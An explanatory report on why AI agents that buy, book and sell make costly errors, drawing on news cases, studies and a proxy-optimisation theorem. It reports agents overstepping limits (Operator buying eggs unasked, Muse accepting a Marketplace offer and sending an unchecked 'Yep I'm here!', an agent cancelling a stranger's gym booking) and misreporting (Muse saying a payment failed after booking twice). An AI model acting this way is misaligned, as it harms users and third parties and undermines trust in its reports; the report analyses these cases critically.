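# Why AI assistants that can buy and book still make costly errors

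## What can an assistant with power to buy and book do?

An AI assistant for shopping and travel is a computer program that acts for a person through websites and other software, and can spend that person's money. A chatbot only answers in text. If someone wants a hotel in Leeds on Friday, a chatbot can name a few, but an assistant can also open a hotel's site, fill in the dates and pay. The user is the person the assistant acts for, and whose money or name it uses. The companies that sell these programs mostly call them "agents".

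Assistants that can buy and book reached a mass audience in the autumn of 2026. Even when its software works, an assistant can do exactly what the user asked and still leave them out of pocket, short of time or in danger, usually because it lacked information about the user's situation. Nobody can foresee every consequence of a purchase, but people can foresee the kinds of failure that come from missing information, because these recur.

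### How an assistant works

The assistant is built on a large language model, a system that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce more text. Ordinary chatbots use the same models, but an agent runs in a loop, as an Associated Press report explains in the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard*.

The model receives the user's request and other information from the surrounding software, such as earlier messages, stored notes about the user, and the contents of any connected calendar or email account. It then produces an instruction for one action, such as opening a page, clicking a button or requesting a list of fares from an airline's software. The software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model uses the request and the result to choose the next action. This repeats until the model treats the task as done, hits an obstacle or stops with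 a question for the user.

To book the hotel in Leeds, the assistant might search, get a list of forty hotels, filter them by price, open three, fill in a form and reach a page with a total and a button to pay. Each choice depends on the information the model has at that moment. Suppose the user's father, who walks with a stick, is coming too. If he isn't mentioned in the request, the notes or the calendar, the model won't consider him at any step.

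An assistant acts through a web browser and through connectors, which are direct software links to services such as Gmail. Anthropic's assistant, Claude Duet, controls a browser on a computer in the cloud with commands to open pages, click and type, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026). Connectors let the assistant use a service without opening its web page, and Duet works with more than 6,000 of them, CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app* reports. Because the browser does not run on the user's phone, the assistant can continue with nobody watching. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta promises that its assistant, Muse, will keep working after people close the app, and come back when something changes or when it needs approval.

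A second program usually checks the assistant's actions. When Muse proposes an action, a separate system called Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Anthropic runs an automated check on whether each of Duet's actions matches what the user intended. OpenAI has a blunter rule for its assistants, which it calls dots. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*, a dot that has no task and is looking for something useful to do can only read, and cannot send messages, change anything in the user's apps or control the browser.

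### How it gets a payment method and its orders

The companies have taken care to keep the user's card details from the model. Muse pays through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. At the more than a million businesses that accept Link, Muse uses a payment method the user has already saved. For other shops, Link issues a single-use virtual card for the purchase the user approved. Either way, the user approves the total in the chat, and Muse never sees the underlying payment details. Duet can pay through Link or through Shop Pay, the equivalent from the shop-software firm Shopify, and it needs the user's approval for every payment. A single-use card protects well against theft of the card number, but it doesn't prevent an unwise purchase.

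Amazon's shopping assistant, called Rufus until May 2026 and now Alexa for Shopping, can buy with less involvement from the customer. The customer sets a price, and the assistant buys the item automatically once the price falls to that level. It uses the customer's default card and address, and the customer then has 24 hours to cancel, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them*.

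That price trigger is a simple standing instruction, a general order that the user gives in advance. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026), a study of how far shopping assistants should go on their own, gives two looser examples, "keep me stocked" and "buy the best match and don't ping me unless you have to". Amazon's trigger fixes the product and the price, but "keep me stocked" leaves the assistant to choose the brand, quantity and date, and "the best match" leaves it to decide what counts as best.

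Users can also permit actions in advance without ordering them. Muse's permissions can cover a particular task, service, transaction or period, and some users click "always allow" and don't think about it again. Folha de Pernambuco's *OpenAI lança Dot, assistente pessoal de IA e rival do Muse* reports that users of dots can set rules on what the assistant may do alone and what needs their authorisation. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) quotes OpenAI's December 2026 announcement that dots had become less likely to ask for permission the user had already given, while still checking before important actions. Most people surely want this on an ordinary day, but it means that much depends on what the user understood the earlier permission to cover.

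### From recommending to paying

Shimizu and colleagues arrange what an assistant can do about a product as a ladder with five rungs:

1. Recommend: suggest an item.
2. Shortlist: narrow the field to a few candidates.
3. Cart: put an item in the shop's basket.
4. Checkout: begin the payment process.
5. Purchase: place the order and pay.

At any point the assistant can also step off the ladder, by looking up more information, asking the user a question or stopping.

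The researchers count an assistant as committing if it adds an item to the cart or goes further, because it is then acting in the transaction rather than only advising. The exact cut-off made little difference in their main tests, where 97% of the commitments they counted were checkouts or purchases. The exception was Llama-4-Maverick, which often stopped at the cart when the product information was poor. Counting commitments from checkout instead would lower its rate in those cases from 77% to 10%.

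For a user whose card is on file, the step that matters is higher up this ladder. Filling a cart binds nobody, but a purchase is a commitment in the stricter sense of a step that binds the user. Other transactions can become binding in other ways. A hotel reservation can bind the guest before any money moves if the hotel charges for no-shows. An assistant selling something for the user can make a commitment by sending a one-line message accepting an offer, without a checkout page.

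Commitments also differ in reversibility, which is how fully the user can undo them and at what cost. Amazon gives customers a day to cancel, while a final sale has no such window. The usual safeguard is therefore to ask for the user's confirmation immediately before the commitment. Duet's confirmation request shows the proposed action, its destination and its contents, including any recipients.

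### How many people use them

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that by late October more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had started using it, and that shopping was the most common use, at an average of $200 per purchase. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* reported the figures. The average suggests that people trust Muse with more than small everyday purchases, although a few flights can raise an average considerably.

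OpenAI introduced dots on 29 September for its more expensive plans. On 2 December, it extended them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide, and across plans to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). In one of the company's examples of everyday use, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

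Claude Duet is by far the smallest of the three launches. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (21 October 2026) announced a research preview, open by waitlist to US subscribers on two paid plans. Anthropic designed it for professionals and small-business owners, and acknowledges it is less effective at personal tasks such as booking tickets. Google, Microsoft and several start-ups have rival products.

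None of these assistants can shop everywhere. Amazon blocked Muse from its site soon after the launch, citing privacy and security risks, according to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent*.

Downloads are a poor guide to how many people let an assistant buy things. In November 2026, Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, put the share of US shoppers who use agents for purchases at 8%. Earlier that year, Global Payments, a commerce-software company, reported that 39% of shoppers in China had made a purchase with one. The gap is probably real, but the figures come from two firms, and the US figure covers shoppers who use agents while the Chinese figure covers anyone who has ever bought with one. So they don't show that Chinese shoppers are five times as keen to buy this way.

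Another Salesforce survey, of more than 2,500 consumers in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia, had similar results. The Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, in *Salesforce* (2026), reported that 31% had tried a personal agent and that 19% of those users, or about 6% of everyone surveyed, had used it at the payment stage. 73% of consumers were not ready to trust an agent with their credit card details. Among agent users, 36% said they had set up a separate credit card for the agent, nearly twice the share who had used one to pay. Perhaps many had not yet used the card, or perhaps some answered the survey inaccurately.

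Some larger figures count more than the purchases AI makes itself. Salesforce's forecast that AI would influence $75.8 billion of online sales in the week around Black Friday, 21% of the total, includes purchases people made themselves after an AI tool suggested something. Amazon's count of more than 250 million customers for its assistant in 2026 includes people who only asked it to compare products. Estimates of how many people would let AI buy for them also vary widely. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* reports that 6% would let an agent make a purchase on its own, while a poll for the advertising agency Croud found that 69% would let AI buy something without their approving the transaction. Much of that difference must come from the wording.

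### Five kinds of error

When an assistant's purchase, booking or sale turns out badly, the cause usually falls under one or more of these headings:

- Execution error: the assistant does something other than what the user asked. It books two rooms instead of one.
- Broken constraint: it ignores a limit that the user stated. Muse apparently suggested to a buyer that the seller would take $100 less than the minimum he had set.
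- Omitted need: something matters to the user in this purchase, but the user did not state it and the assistant did not take it into account. The hotel for the father with the stick has three flights of stairs and no lift.
- Overreach: the assistant makes a commitment that the user would not have allowed it to make without asking first. It buys shoes of the right size and style from a shop that accepts no returns.
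- Harm to other people: the cost falls on somebody besides the user. A buyer turns up at a house late at night because the assistant has agreed to a pickup that the seller knows nothing about.

One event can belong under several headings. The late-night visit to a Muse user in Toronto began with overreach, because Muse had accepted the buyer's offer and given out the address without checking with the seller.

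Anyone can spot an execution error or a broken constraint by comparing the request with the receipt. That comparison won't reveal an omitted need, because the request never mentioned it. An omitted need depends on situational facts, which are facts about the user's life that are relevant to the purchase, such as plans, companions, health, money and other bookings. The assistant may have no access to these facts, or it may have them in a connected calendar and fail to use them.

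Overreach is also hard to see because the purchase may suit the user's taste perfectly. Shimizu and colleagues describe a shopper who dislikes stiff, narrow shoes, and an assistant that finds her a discounted sneaker with a wide toe. The recommendation is good, but whether the assistant should buy the shoes without asking depends on whether the product information settles her worry about the fit, whether she can return them, how the price compares with what she normally accepts, and whether there is any hurry. The fact that she has given the assistant her card shows only that it is technically able to pay.

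To measure overreach, the researchers asked fifteen people to play the shopper from a written profile and choose the furthest action they would allow the assistant to take without confirmation. The researchers counted anything beyond that as overreach. These limits are a reasonable proxy for a real customer's wishes, but they may not match them exactly.

This report is mainly about omitted needs and overreach, which often occur together. For example, an assistant that does not know about the father has no particular reason to stop and ask about the stairs. Deliberate deception by sellers or attackers, such as instructions hidden in a web page, is a separate cause of bad purchases that this report does not cover.

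## What has gone wrong when people let assistants buy, book and sell?

Most of the documented cases involve Muse, which has more users than its rivals. The sums are small. The largest was a hotel charge of about $400, which the hotel cancelled, and the best-known case began with a keyboard on sale for 15 Canadian dollars. But in each case somebody recorded the request and what the assistant did next, so it is usually possible to work out which fact would have prevented the error.

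### A hotel room booked twice

A few days after Muse's release, a journalist at The Information, a technology news site, asked it to book two nights at a Marriott in Santa Monica, California. The journalist supplied card details through a process involving Chase bank and Stripe. Muse then showed an error message that the payment had failed and no money had left the card, although the payment had gone through. When the journalist produced a screenshot of the charge, Muse provided a Marriott confirmation number, but it had booked the same stay twice. Hotel staff cancelled one booking, which saved the journalist $408 plus taxes and fees.

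These details come from Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), a French summary of The Information's article. AI software wrote and published the summary without a human reading it first, so the details deserve some caution. For instance, the $414 in the headline is hard to reconcile with $408 before tax, because $6 would be an unusually low hotel tax. The summary includes no reply from Meta.

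This was an execution error, not a lack of information about the journalist's life. Muse needed to check whether the first payment had gone through, which the hotel or the card company could have confirmed. Muse may have tried again after the supposed failure, though the summary doesn't explain where the second booking came from. The false message made things worse, because a user who believes a payment has failed has little reason to look for a duplicate. The hotel cooperated, and the journalist lost some time. If the room had been non-refundable, the mistake would probably have been expensive.

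Other early trials of Muse failed more openly. PYMNTS's *Meta's Muse Can't Order a Pizza Without Help* describes three basic errands at the launch, all of which gave Muse trouble. The testers had to share login details through a secure link and connect apps one at a time, and then a checkout didn't go through. PYMNTS blamed the set-up rather than the AI's reasoning. A checkout that visibly fails is annoying, but it does much less harm than one that succeeds while the assistant reports a failure.

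### The $31 eggs

The standard example of an assistant buying without permission dates from February 2025, when the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an early OpenAI assistant, to find cheap eggs he could have delivered. Operator ordered a dozen, and the bill came to $31.

Fowler had asked Operator for a search, and it made a purchase. The price made the story famous, but the order would have been overreach even at $5. Fowler hadn't said whether he wanted to buy anything yet, and Operator could have found out by asking him before paying.

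Muse and Duet now ask for that approval before they pay. A sale, however, can go wrong without any payment by the user.

### The buyer at the door

Matt Robb, the Toronto user mentioned earlier who had a late-night visitor, is a consumer technology reviewer who handed his Facebook Marketplace listings to Muse as an experiment. He had listed a Logitech keyboard for CA$15. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* describes his screenshots, in which the buyer received a pickup location and replied that he would come that night between 8 and 10 pm.

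The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 pm and sent several messages, but nobody came down. At 9:27 an automatic reply went out from Robb's account: "Yep I'm here!" Robb was unavailable and knew nothing about this. At 9:38 the buyer left, upset, and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then apologised to the buyer in Robb's name and offered to complete the sale another day. It told Robb what had happened only after that, according to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, a Czech report on the case.

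Robb and Meta at first seemed to disagree about whether he had permitted this. Robb said he had never approved the deal or the pickup. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, replied publicly that he had contacted Robb to investigate. He added that when Meta had looked into similar reports, it had consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, pointed out that Singleton's reply didn't settle Robb's case, and that Robb's screenshots didn't prove Muse had exceeded its permissions either.

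Robb then went through the records with Meta's team and traced the problem to a permission he had given while setting up Muse. He had let it send automatic messages to interested buyers, choosing "Allow Always" over a one-time permission. The messages followed a template that included a pickup address he had entered himself. But he had expected Muse to ask him before it accepted a particular offer. Meta said its review had found no breach of the privacy rules in force, and Robb says the company promised to explain the scope of the permission more clearly.

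So Robb had given Muse permission to message buyers, but Muse used it to make a deal he didn't want. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* attributes the problem to the difference between permitting a task and approving each action within it. That seems right, because "Send messages to buyers" sounds like permission to answer questions about the keyboard, but a message on Marketplace can also close a sale and bring a buyer to the seller's home.

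Muse also had no confirmation that Robb would be at home and willing to come downstairs between 8 and 10. Asking him that afternoon would have prevented the wasted trip, whatever the permission covered. Instead, the automatic reply claimed he was at home, which neither Muse nor anyone else had checked. Muse later recommended that the replies no longer make this claim without confirmation.

Robb was also the seller whose minimum price Muse apparently undercut by $100, on a different listing. In that case, Muse already had the information it needed. Meta acknowledged the error when the Associated Press asked, but offered no further comment, according to the Los Angeles Times. It is the only mistake in his story that the company has accepted. The account of the evening relies on Robb and his screenshots.

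Robb and the buyer made up, and the buyer later bought something else from him. Little money was at stake, but the buyer had lost an evening and Robb had a negative rating. Robb worried more about what might have happened if a stranger had turned up at the home of "someone more vulnerable". He has since disconnected Muse from most of his apps, though he would consider using it again. He also proposed labelling automatic replies "Sent By Muse". With that label, the buyer would at least have known that software wrote the message saying the seller was in.

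### Christmas shopping, with approvals

Reuters (2026) gave Muse a more ordinary job: buying presents for five fictional family members between 9 and 20 November 2026, with a total budget of $200 and delivery by 23 November. Muse asked about the recipients, made suggestions, and requested approval before each purchase. It bought five presents and stayed within the budget. Nothing in this test resembled what happened with the eggs or the keyboard, but there were still problems.

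When Reuters asked for athletic shoes, Muse set a $60 limit so that the whole list would fit into $200. That was reasonable, even generous, because an equal split would have left $40 per person. But Muse suggested only Skechers until Reuters told it to raise the shoe budget, when it added Nike and Adidas. Both brands sell plenty of shoes for less than $60, so the limit can't fully explain why Muse left them out, and Reuters gives no other explanation. Muse finally bought Nike sneakers for $68, more than a third of the total budget, though a suitable pair may well have been available for less.

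This error is closest to an omitted need. A teenager who wants sneakers for Christmas may care a lot about the brand, and nobody had told Muse which brand to look for. It would also have helped to ask whether $60 was a real limit for the shoes or just a convenient way to divide the money. Reuters reporters noticed the problem because they knew what else was on the market. A user who knew less about shoe prices could have happily approved the Skechers, since a request to approve one pair doesn't show the pairs the assistant never considered.

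Limited access to shops also narrowed Muse's choice. Amazon was already off limits, and Muse couldn't scan Target's site for suggestions. It found a $17 cube toy at Kohl's but couldn't buy it because Kohl's doesn't support purchases by outside assistants. Walmart's login requirement, which Meta called "expected behaviour", reduced the options for an educational toy. Muse eventually bought a sorting cube from Michaels, an arts and crafts chain.

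Muse had trouble even with a partner shop, the cosmetics chain Ulta. It tried three times to buy a $25.99 skincare set there before buying from Sephora instead. Ulta said its automated security had blocked some of the requests, while Meta called the claim that Ulta was blocking Muse "inaccurate". Altogether, Muse failed to complete a purchase 11 times, and Meta declined to comment on the failures. Those 11 failures and the five successful purchases don't give a meaningful failure rate, because some of the attempts were repeats for the same item and several failures came from the shops' own restrictions.

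The deliveries went worse than the shopping. Two of the five presents arrived on time, two arrived a day late, and the fifth had still not arrived when Reuters published its report on 30 November. The request included the deadline, but the late deliveries were Muse's error only if the shops' delivery estimates already showed that the presents would be late, or if Muse ordered them too close to the deadline. Reuters doesn't establish either.

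Using invented recipients made the test cleaner but also easier, because none of them could turn out to be allergic to the skincare set or to already own the headphones. The test could show that Muse was able to shop within a budget, but it was unlikely to catch a present that seemed suitable but was wrong for the recipient.

In a smaller case, Kelly Slessor, who runs the Australian company Tribe Gen AI, asked her assistant, Beans, to book a hair appointment. Beans made the booking and reported that it had also turned down an extra, a cut or trim for $76.50. Slessor had never asked it to make that decision. Inside Retail's *Who makes the cut when Meta’s Muse AI goes shopping?* tells the story from her side.

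Beans chose the cheaper option without asking Slessor whether she wanted her hair cut, and it had no obvious way to find out otherwise. This saved her some money and a sales pitch if she didn't want a trim, but if she did, her appointment would leave out something she wanted. Declining an offer isn't a commitment, so this wasn't overreach in the strict sense. Beans also told her what it had done, so she could presumably still ring the salon.

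### When strangers bear the cost

In an Australian case from earlier in 2026, the person who lost out had no dealings with the user, unlike Robb's buyer, who had agreed to take part in the sale.

Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products to businesses, asked an assistant to get him into a popular gym class. The assistant ran on the OpenClaw platform and used Anthropic's Claude as its model. It reserved places well before the normal booking period opened. But Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and he asked about moving to the top.

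The assistant removed a stranger who was first in the queue for the class. According to TechSpot, its message to Andrew described this as a test of whether the booking system would allow it, and said he had moved up from fourth to third. He still didn't have a place in the class. When Andrew asked it to reverse the cancellation, it replied, "Bad news – I can't add them back."

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* says that Andrew asked the assistant to move him up the list, while TechSpot says he asked whether it could. If TechSpot is right, the assistant could have answered "only by removing other people" and left the list alone. Even if Axios is right, hardly anyone who asks for a better place in a queue wants the person at the front removed.

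Unlike in the hotel booking, the assistant had the relevant information, since its own message referred to "other people's reservations". Knowing more about Andrew's diary or fitness goals would have made no difference. He had not stated a limit that most people would take for granted. The case therefore involves harm to another person and probably overreach as well, because Andrew's attempt to restore the cancelled place suggests he would have refused permission to cancel it. The evidence is thin. TechSpot's report relies on Andrew's account and on messages he received, and it includes no reply from the gym, Anthropic or the firm behind the booking system.

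In a test by The Verge, a technology publication, an assistant again caused problems for strangers, but this time the user had told it to. Reporter Mia Sato used Muse on The RealReal, a marketplace for secondhand luxury goods, where most items are one of a kind. When a shopper adds an item to their cart, the site holds it for 20 minutes so that nobody else can buy it. Sato had Muse add the ten newest listings from a favourite brand to her cart, and add them again whenever the hold ran out. Apart from short gaps, other shoppers couldn't buy the items for much of the day, until Sato ended the experiment without buying anything, as she had always intended.

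Radar Digital's *Meta AI agent reserves luxury products for hours* (2026) stresses that Muse did not decide on its own to block the goods. It says Sato told Muse at the start to repeat the process each time the holds expired. A second summary, EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Repeatedly Put The RealReal Listings Back in a Cart* (2026), says she repeated the request herself every 20 minutes. The difference matters for judging the assistant because in Radar Digital's account one instruction tied up the goods for hours with little further effort from her, whereas in EconoTimes' account she was closely involved throughout and Muse did little more than save her some clicking.

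Muse made no execution error in either version, and no fact about Sato's life would have changed the result. The relevant fact was that the shop limits its holds so that shoppers can't reserve items indefinitely. There is no evidence that another customer lost a purchase. But the test does show a weakness in treating payment as the only step that needs care, because on this site putting an item in the cart stops everyone else from buying it, even though the user hasn't committed to anything.

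Meta told The Verge that users can intervene and that it designed Muse to ask for authorisation before purchases. That is a fair description of the product, but in this case there was no purchase to authorise. Luke Friang, The RealReal's chief technology officer, said the company would keep admitting outside assistants and that it has protections against automated activity that harms its customers' experience.

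### Why these stories give no error rate

People tell these stories because they are striking. Hardly anyone posts screenshots of a hotel booking that went smoothly, and journalists who try a new product are partly looking for its limits. Sato gave an order that few real shoppers would give. Robb and Andrew both work with technology and were trying out an assistant rather than relying on it. Millions of people are trying Muse, and by Zuckerberg's count over a quarter of its weekly active users shop with it. With that many users, a few stories like these would appear every month whether the assistant was very reliable or very unreliable, so estimates of how often assistants fail have to come from controlled tests.

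Singleton's reply to Robb implies that Meta had received similar complaints before, but he didn't say how many. Even a full count might mislead if Meta sorted the complaints by whether Muse had followed its instructions and permissions. By that standard, Robb's pickup could count as correct operation, and so could the day that items, possibly handbags, were reserved in Sato's cart.

The selection also hides errors. People noticed the double booking because a charge appeared on a card, and the keyboard sale because a man was standing outside a building. A user whose assistant picks a worse flight, or never shows them the shoes they would have liked best, may not find out that anything went wrong. Many omitted needs probably lead to errors like these, which nobody posts about.

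## How can a booking match the request and still be the wrong one?

An invented example, with invented prices, makes it possible to put a figure on what an omitted need can cost.

A woman is giving a talk in another city tomorrow morning, and she asks her assistant for the cheapest flight there today. It finds two fares:

- Fare A costs 140 euros. The flight lands after the last train into the city has left, a suitcase costs extra, and the airline gives no refunds.
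- Fare B costs 200 euros. The flight lands at six in the evening, the price includes a suitcase, and she can change the date for free.

The assistant buys fare A, and the receipt matches the request. But she has a suitcase, which costs 55 euros at the airport, and without a train she needs a taxi for 40. That brings fare A to 235 euros. There is also a 20% chance that the organisers will move the talk, and then she would have to buy fare A again. A 20% chance of paying another 140 euros adds 28 to the expected cost, meaning the average over many trips like this one:

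140 + 55 + 40 + (0.2 × 140) = 263 euros

Fare B costs 200 euros whatever happens. The assistant appeared to save her 60 euros and in fact lost her 63.

The calculation favours fare A in two ways. It leaves out the inconvenience of reaching a hotel after midnight before a morning talk, and it assumes that the airline would transfer the suitcase fee to the new ticket. If she had to pay that fee again, fare A would cost another 11 euros on average. The calculation also favours fare B by assuming that "free" changes are free, whereas many airlines charge the difference if the new flight is more expensive.

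Fare A would be the right choice for a traveller who had only a backpack and a friend collecting her by car. It would cost her 168 euros on average, 32 less than fare B. Adding either the suitcase or the taxi would make fare A the more expensive option, at 223 euros with just the suitcase and 208 with just the taxi. The risk of a new date matters less, and would need to be above 43% to justify fare B on its own. Which fare is cheaper therefore depends on her luggage, whether someone can collect her and how likely her date is to change, so nobody can work it out from the two fares alone.

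Her suitcase, her journey from the airport and her uncertain date are needs her request left out. She probably didn't mention the suitcase because she always takes one. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a study of how well assistants handle what users leave unsaid, gives a similar example. A user in a medical appointment asks a phone assistant for "Do Not Disturb", and it silences everything, including calls from emergency contacts. The study calls the literal reading in such cases "incomplete rather than wrong", a description that also fits fare A.

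### Why the cheapest fare lacks what nobody mentioned

Fare A was worse than fare B in three separate ways, and this wasn't bad luck. Sellers charge for features, so they can usually offer a lower price by leaving some out. Two more invented fares, C and D, fill the gap between A and B:

| Fare | Price | Suitcase included | Lands before the last train | Free changes | Expected cost to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
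| A | €140 | No | No | No | €263 |
| C | €165 | Yes | No | No | €238 |
| D | €180 | Yes | Yes | No | €216 |
| B | €200 | Yes | Yes | Yes | €200 |

If she asks for the cheapest flight, she gets flight A. If she asks for the cheapest flight with a suitcase, she gets flight C and still needs a taxi. If she adds that she must catch the train, she gets flight D and still can't change the date. Each flight matches her request, but choosing the lowest price leaves out anything she needed and didn't mention.

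Real fares don't always follow this pattern. A noon flight can be cheaper than an evening one because fewer people want it, and still be more convenient. But sellers offer many stripped-down products, and anyone who sorts by price and takes the first result will often end up with one.

Retailers exploited this long before AI assistants existed. Ellison and Ellison (2009), in *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, studied online shops that competed through a price search engine called Pricewatch. For some products, shoppers became so sensitive to price that a shop raising its price by 1% would lose roughly a quarter of its sales (an elasticity of −25, according to Sara Ellison's slides for the FTC, the US consumer protection agency). The shops responded by charging for add-ons and by advertising a cheap, low-quality product to attract shoppers. When that product rose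 in the price ranking, the shop also sold more of its better ones.

Those shoppers could sort computer memory by price on Pricewatch, but they couldn't search for a decent module with reasonable delivery and return terms. So many used the list to find a cheap shop and then looked around for something better. An assistant that pays for the first item on the list skips that second step, which protected the buyer.

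Some sellers also list a price that omits costs the buyer must pay to get what they asked for, and reveal those costs only later in the purchase. *CAVEAT* (2026), a set of nine test marketplaces for AI shoppers, includes this practice, which is usually called drip pricing. Whether a fare fits that description can depend on the buyer. For someone with a backpack, 140 euros is the full price of fare A, but the speaker would have to pay more.

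An assistant that knows what the user needs can still book the wrong option if it doesn't check the details. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) contains 192 booking situations in which the cheapest option fails one of the user's requirements. The correct choice is usually the cheapest option that meets it. In 46% of the situations used for testing, the relevant detail appears only on an option's own page, so an assistant that compares prices on the results page and goes straight to payment will miss it.

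### The theorem behind the table

In the flight example, the lowest price is a proxy objective, a measurable goal that the assistant pursues in place of everything the user cares about. She wanted to arrive rested, with her clothes, on the right day and without spending too much, but a booking site shows a number only for the price.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the danger informally. A system that optimises some variables and ignores others will often set the ignored ones "to extreme values", and this is bad if somebody cares about them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this idea into a mathematical model with four main assumptions:

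1. A person values several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better. If there are *L* attributes, the person's overall satisfaction, *U*, rises with each of them.
2. Resources are limited. Every attribute uses some up, so once they are all in use, more of one attribute means less of another.
3. Each attribute has a lower bound, a level below which it cannot fall.
4. A machine receives a score to maximise, and this score counts only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*.

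The machine then changes the world step by step to raise its score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in their first theorem that if this process converges, every attribute missing from the score ends at its lower bound.

Suppose the machine has stopped while one of the uncounted attributes is still above its lower bound. Reducing that attribute slightly would free some resources without changing the score. The machine could use those resources to increase an attribute that does count, which would raise the score. So it had not reached the maximum, and it can stop only when every uncounted attribute is at its lower bound.

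An assistant can match the request and still book the wrong thing without being hostile or stupid. An attribute left out of its score has no effect on the choice, however much the person values it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of these four, but resources are limited, so their squares cannot add up to more than 100. The best result is 5 for each, a total of 20. If the score counts only revenue and engagement, and nothing can fall below zero, maximizing it raises those two to about 7 each and reduces the other two to zero, for a total of about 14. In their simulation, the total value rose at first and then fell, whichever two attributes the score included.

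A second theorem gives the conditions under which the damage has no limit. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must eventually lead to a state that is either impossible to achieve or worse than any given level. Second, at least one uncounted attribute must have a lower bound low enough to let it fall very far.

For flights, the attribute that counts is the money left in the user's account, and the uncounted ones are luggage, arrival time and the freedom to change plans. The first theorem then predicts a ticket as bad on all three as any airline will sell, which is fare A.

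### How well a plane ticket fits

The model is not a perfect fit. One reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), the conference where the work first appeared, objected that the assumptions were very strong and that a casual reader could think the theorems proved more than they did. The theorems depend heavily on the assumption that satisfaction and resource use rise with every attribute. Another reviewer thought the model had little to do with real AI systems, which engineers design and test for specific tasks. That objection is weaker now that people ask the same assistant to buy flights, shoes and skincare.

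When products are sold in bundles, asking for one feature can also get the user others she forgot to mention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that one attribute can be reduced slightly and the freed resources used to increase another, whereas an airline sells only a few combinations. If the speaker in the table above had asked only for the cheapest fare with free changes, she would still have got the suitcase and the early arrival with fare B, because nobody offered free changes without them.

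The lower bounds matter even more. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical critique of the theorems, describes a world with only two good things, happiness and beauty, and a machine that maximises happiness alone. If both start at 3, the total falls from 6 to about 4.25, with no beauty left. If both start at 2, the machine reaches the same outcome, but the total is now slightly higher than the original 4. Beauty still falls to zero, its lower bound, but the gain in happiness is larger than the loss of beauty. The second theorem doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees serious damage only if the lower bound is low enough.

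Neth therefore distinguishes between measuring the loss against the best available option and measuring it against the starting point. The speaker's 63-euro loss comes from comparing fare A with fare B, the best option on the list. But she started with no ticket, so if the talk is worth more than 263 euros to her, even fare A leaves her better off than staying at home. Many bad purchases by assistants probably also leave the buyer better off than buying nothing, which helps explain why people keep using assistants.

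The law sets a minimum standard for some features. An airline can't offer a cheaper ticket by skipping safety inspections, and passengers in the EU are entitled to a refund or another flight if the airline cancels, even on the cheapest fare. The law also limits how much of a price sellers can hide. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how well shops' websites work for AI buyers, explains that since May 2025 a US federal rule has required anyone advertising short-term lodging or live-event tickets to show the total price.

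That total can leave out government charges and shipping, as long as the seller discloses them before the customer agrees to pay. A hotel could follow the rule, add the tax at checkout, and still leave an assistant unsure whether the room fits the user's budget. An assistant may handle this better than a person would. In field experiments the study cites, people who saw fees late bought more, and bought higher-quality products, than people who saw them early. But a user can tell an assistant to stop if it can't establish the total.

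The law doesn't regulate when a cheap flight lands, so competition is the only protection for most of the speaker's needs. Competition works well for features that many buyers check. For example, a hotel with dirty rooms soon gets bad reviews and loses guests, even if it's cheap. But on Pricewatch, fierce competition encouraged shops to advertise something worse for the products that people found by price. If millions of assistants sort by price, sellers will have more reason to remove features the assistants don't check.

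Finally, a single purchase can do only limited damage. The assistant chooses once from a short list, whereas the machine in the model keeps acting as long as it can raise its score. As Neth points out, the condition for unlimited loss excludes any case with a limit to how bad things can get. The loss from a plane ticket surely has such a limit, although it can be well above the ticket's price. If there are no taxis after midnight and the speaker misses her talk, she may lose her fee and some goodwill. The losses also add up if she tells the assistant always to book the cheapest flight. At 63 euros a time, twenty similar trips would cost her 1,260 euros.

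### Assistants don't only look at the price

The machine in the theoretical model ignores everything outside its score. Language models, however, learn from text that includes many complaints about late flights and baggage fees, and the evidence shows that they don't choose on price alone.

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 language models choose between hotels based on 179 real properties in New York. One pair was a three-star hotel at $148 a night with a review score of 8.0 and a four-star hotel at $281 with a score of 8.2. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the cheaper hotel, while Microsoft's much smaller Phi-4 Mini chose the more expensive one. Across the same set of tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393.

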